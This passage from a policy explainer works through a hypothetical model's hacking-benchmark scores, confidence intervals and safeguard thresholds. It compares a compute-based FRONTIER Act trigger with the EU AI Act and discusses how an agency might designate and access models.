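| Four weeks later | A second laboratory's result is 212 of 400 new tasks (53%) | The agency lifts the safeguard duty |
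| Eight months later | With new tools, the model solves 300 of 400 fresh tasks (75%) | Safeguards apply again |

The first full test has an interval of about 53% to 63%, so the model could be on either side of the upper threshold. The company has to add safeguards, but the agency can't block release. Combining both laboratories' results gives 444 successes in 800 tasks, or 55.5%, with an interval of about 52% to 59%, which is just low enough to lift the safeguard requirement. If results varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of 4 points, the interval would widen to about 49% to 62%, and the company would have to keep the safeguards.

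The tools added later require no training, so the compute count stays at 6 × 10^25 while the hacking score rises to 75%. The interval is now about 71% to 79%, which is high enough for the agency to block the new version if its safeguards fail.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would impose no duties on this company at any point in the table, because its model never reaches 10^26 operations. The EU presumption would cover the model if the company offered it in the EU, but the EU's AI Act would not tie particular safeguards to the model's hacking score.

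Even the broader filter would miss a capable model from a company with less money. So the law could also let the agency designate a model based on other evidence, as the European Commission can. If the developer publishes the weights, the agency can download the model and test it without the developer's help. For a closed model, the agency would need a tip from a customer, an employee or a security researcher, and the legal power to demand access.
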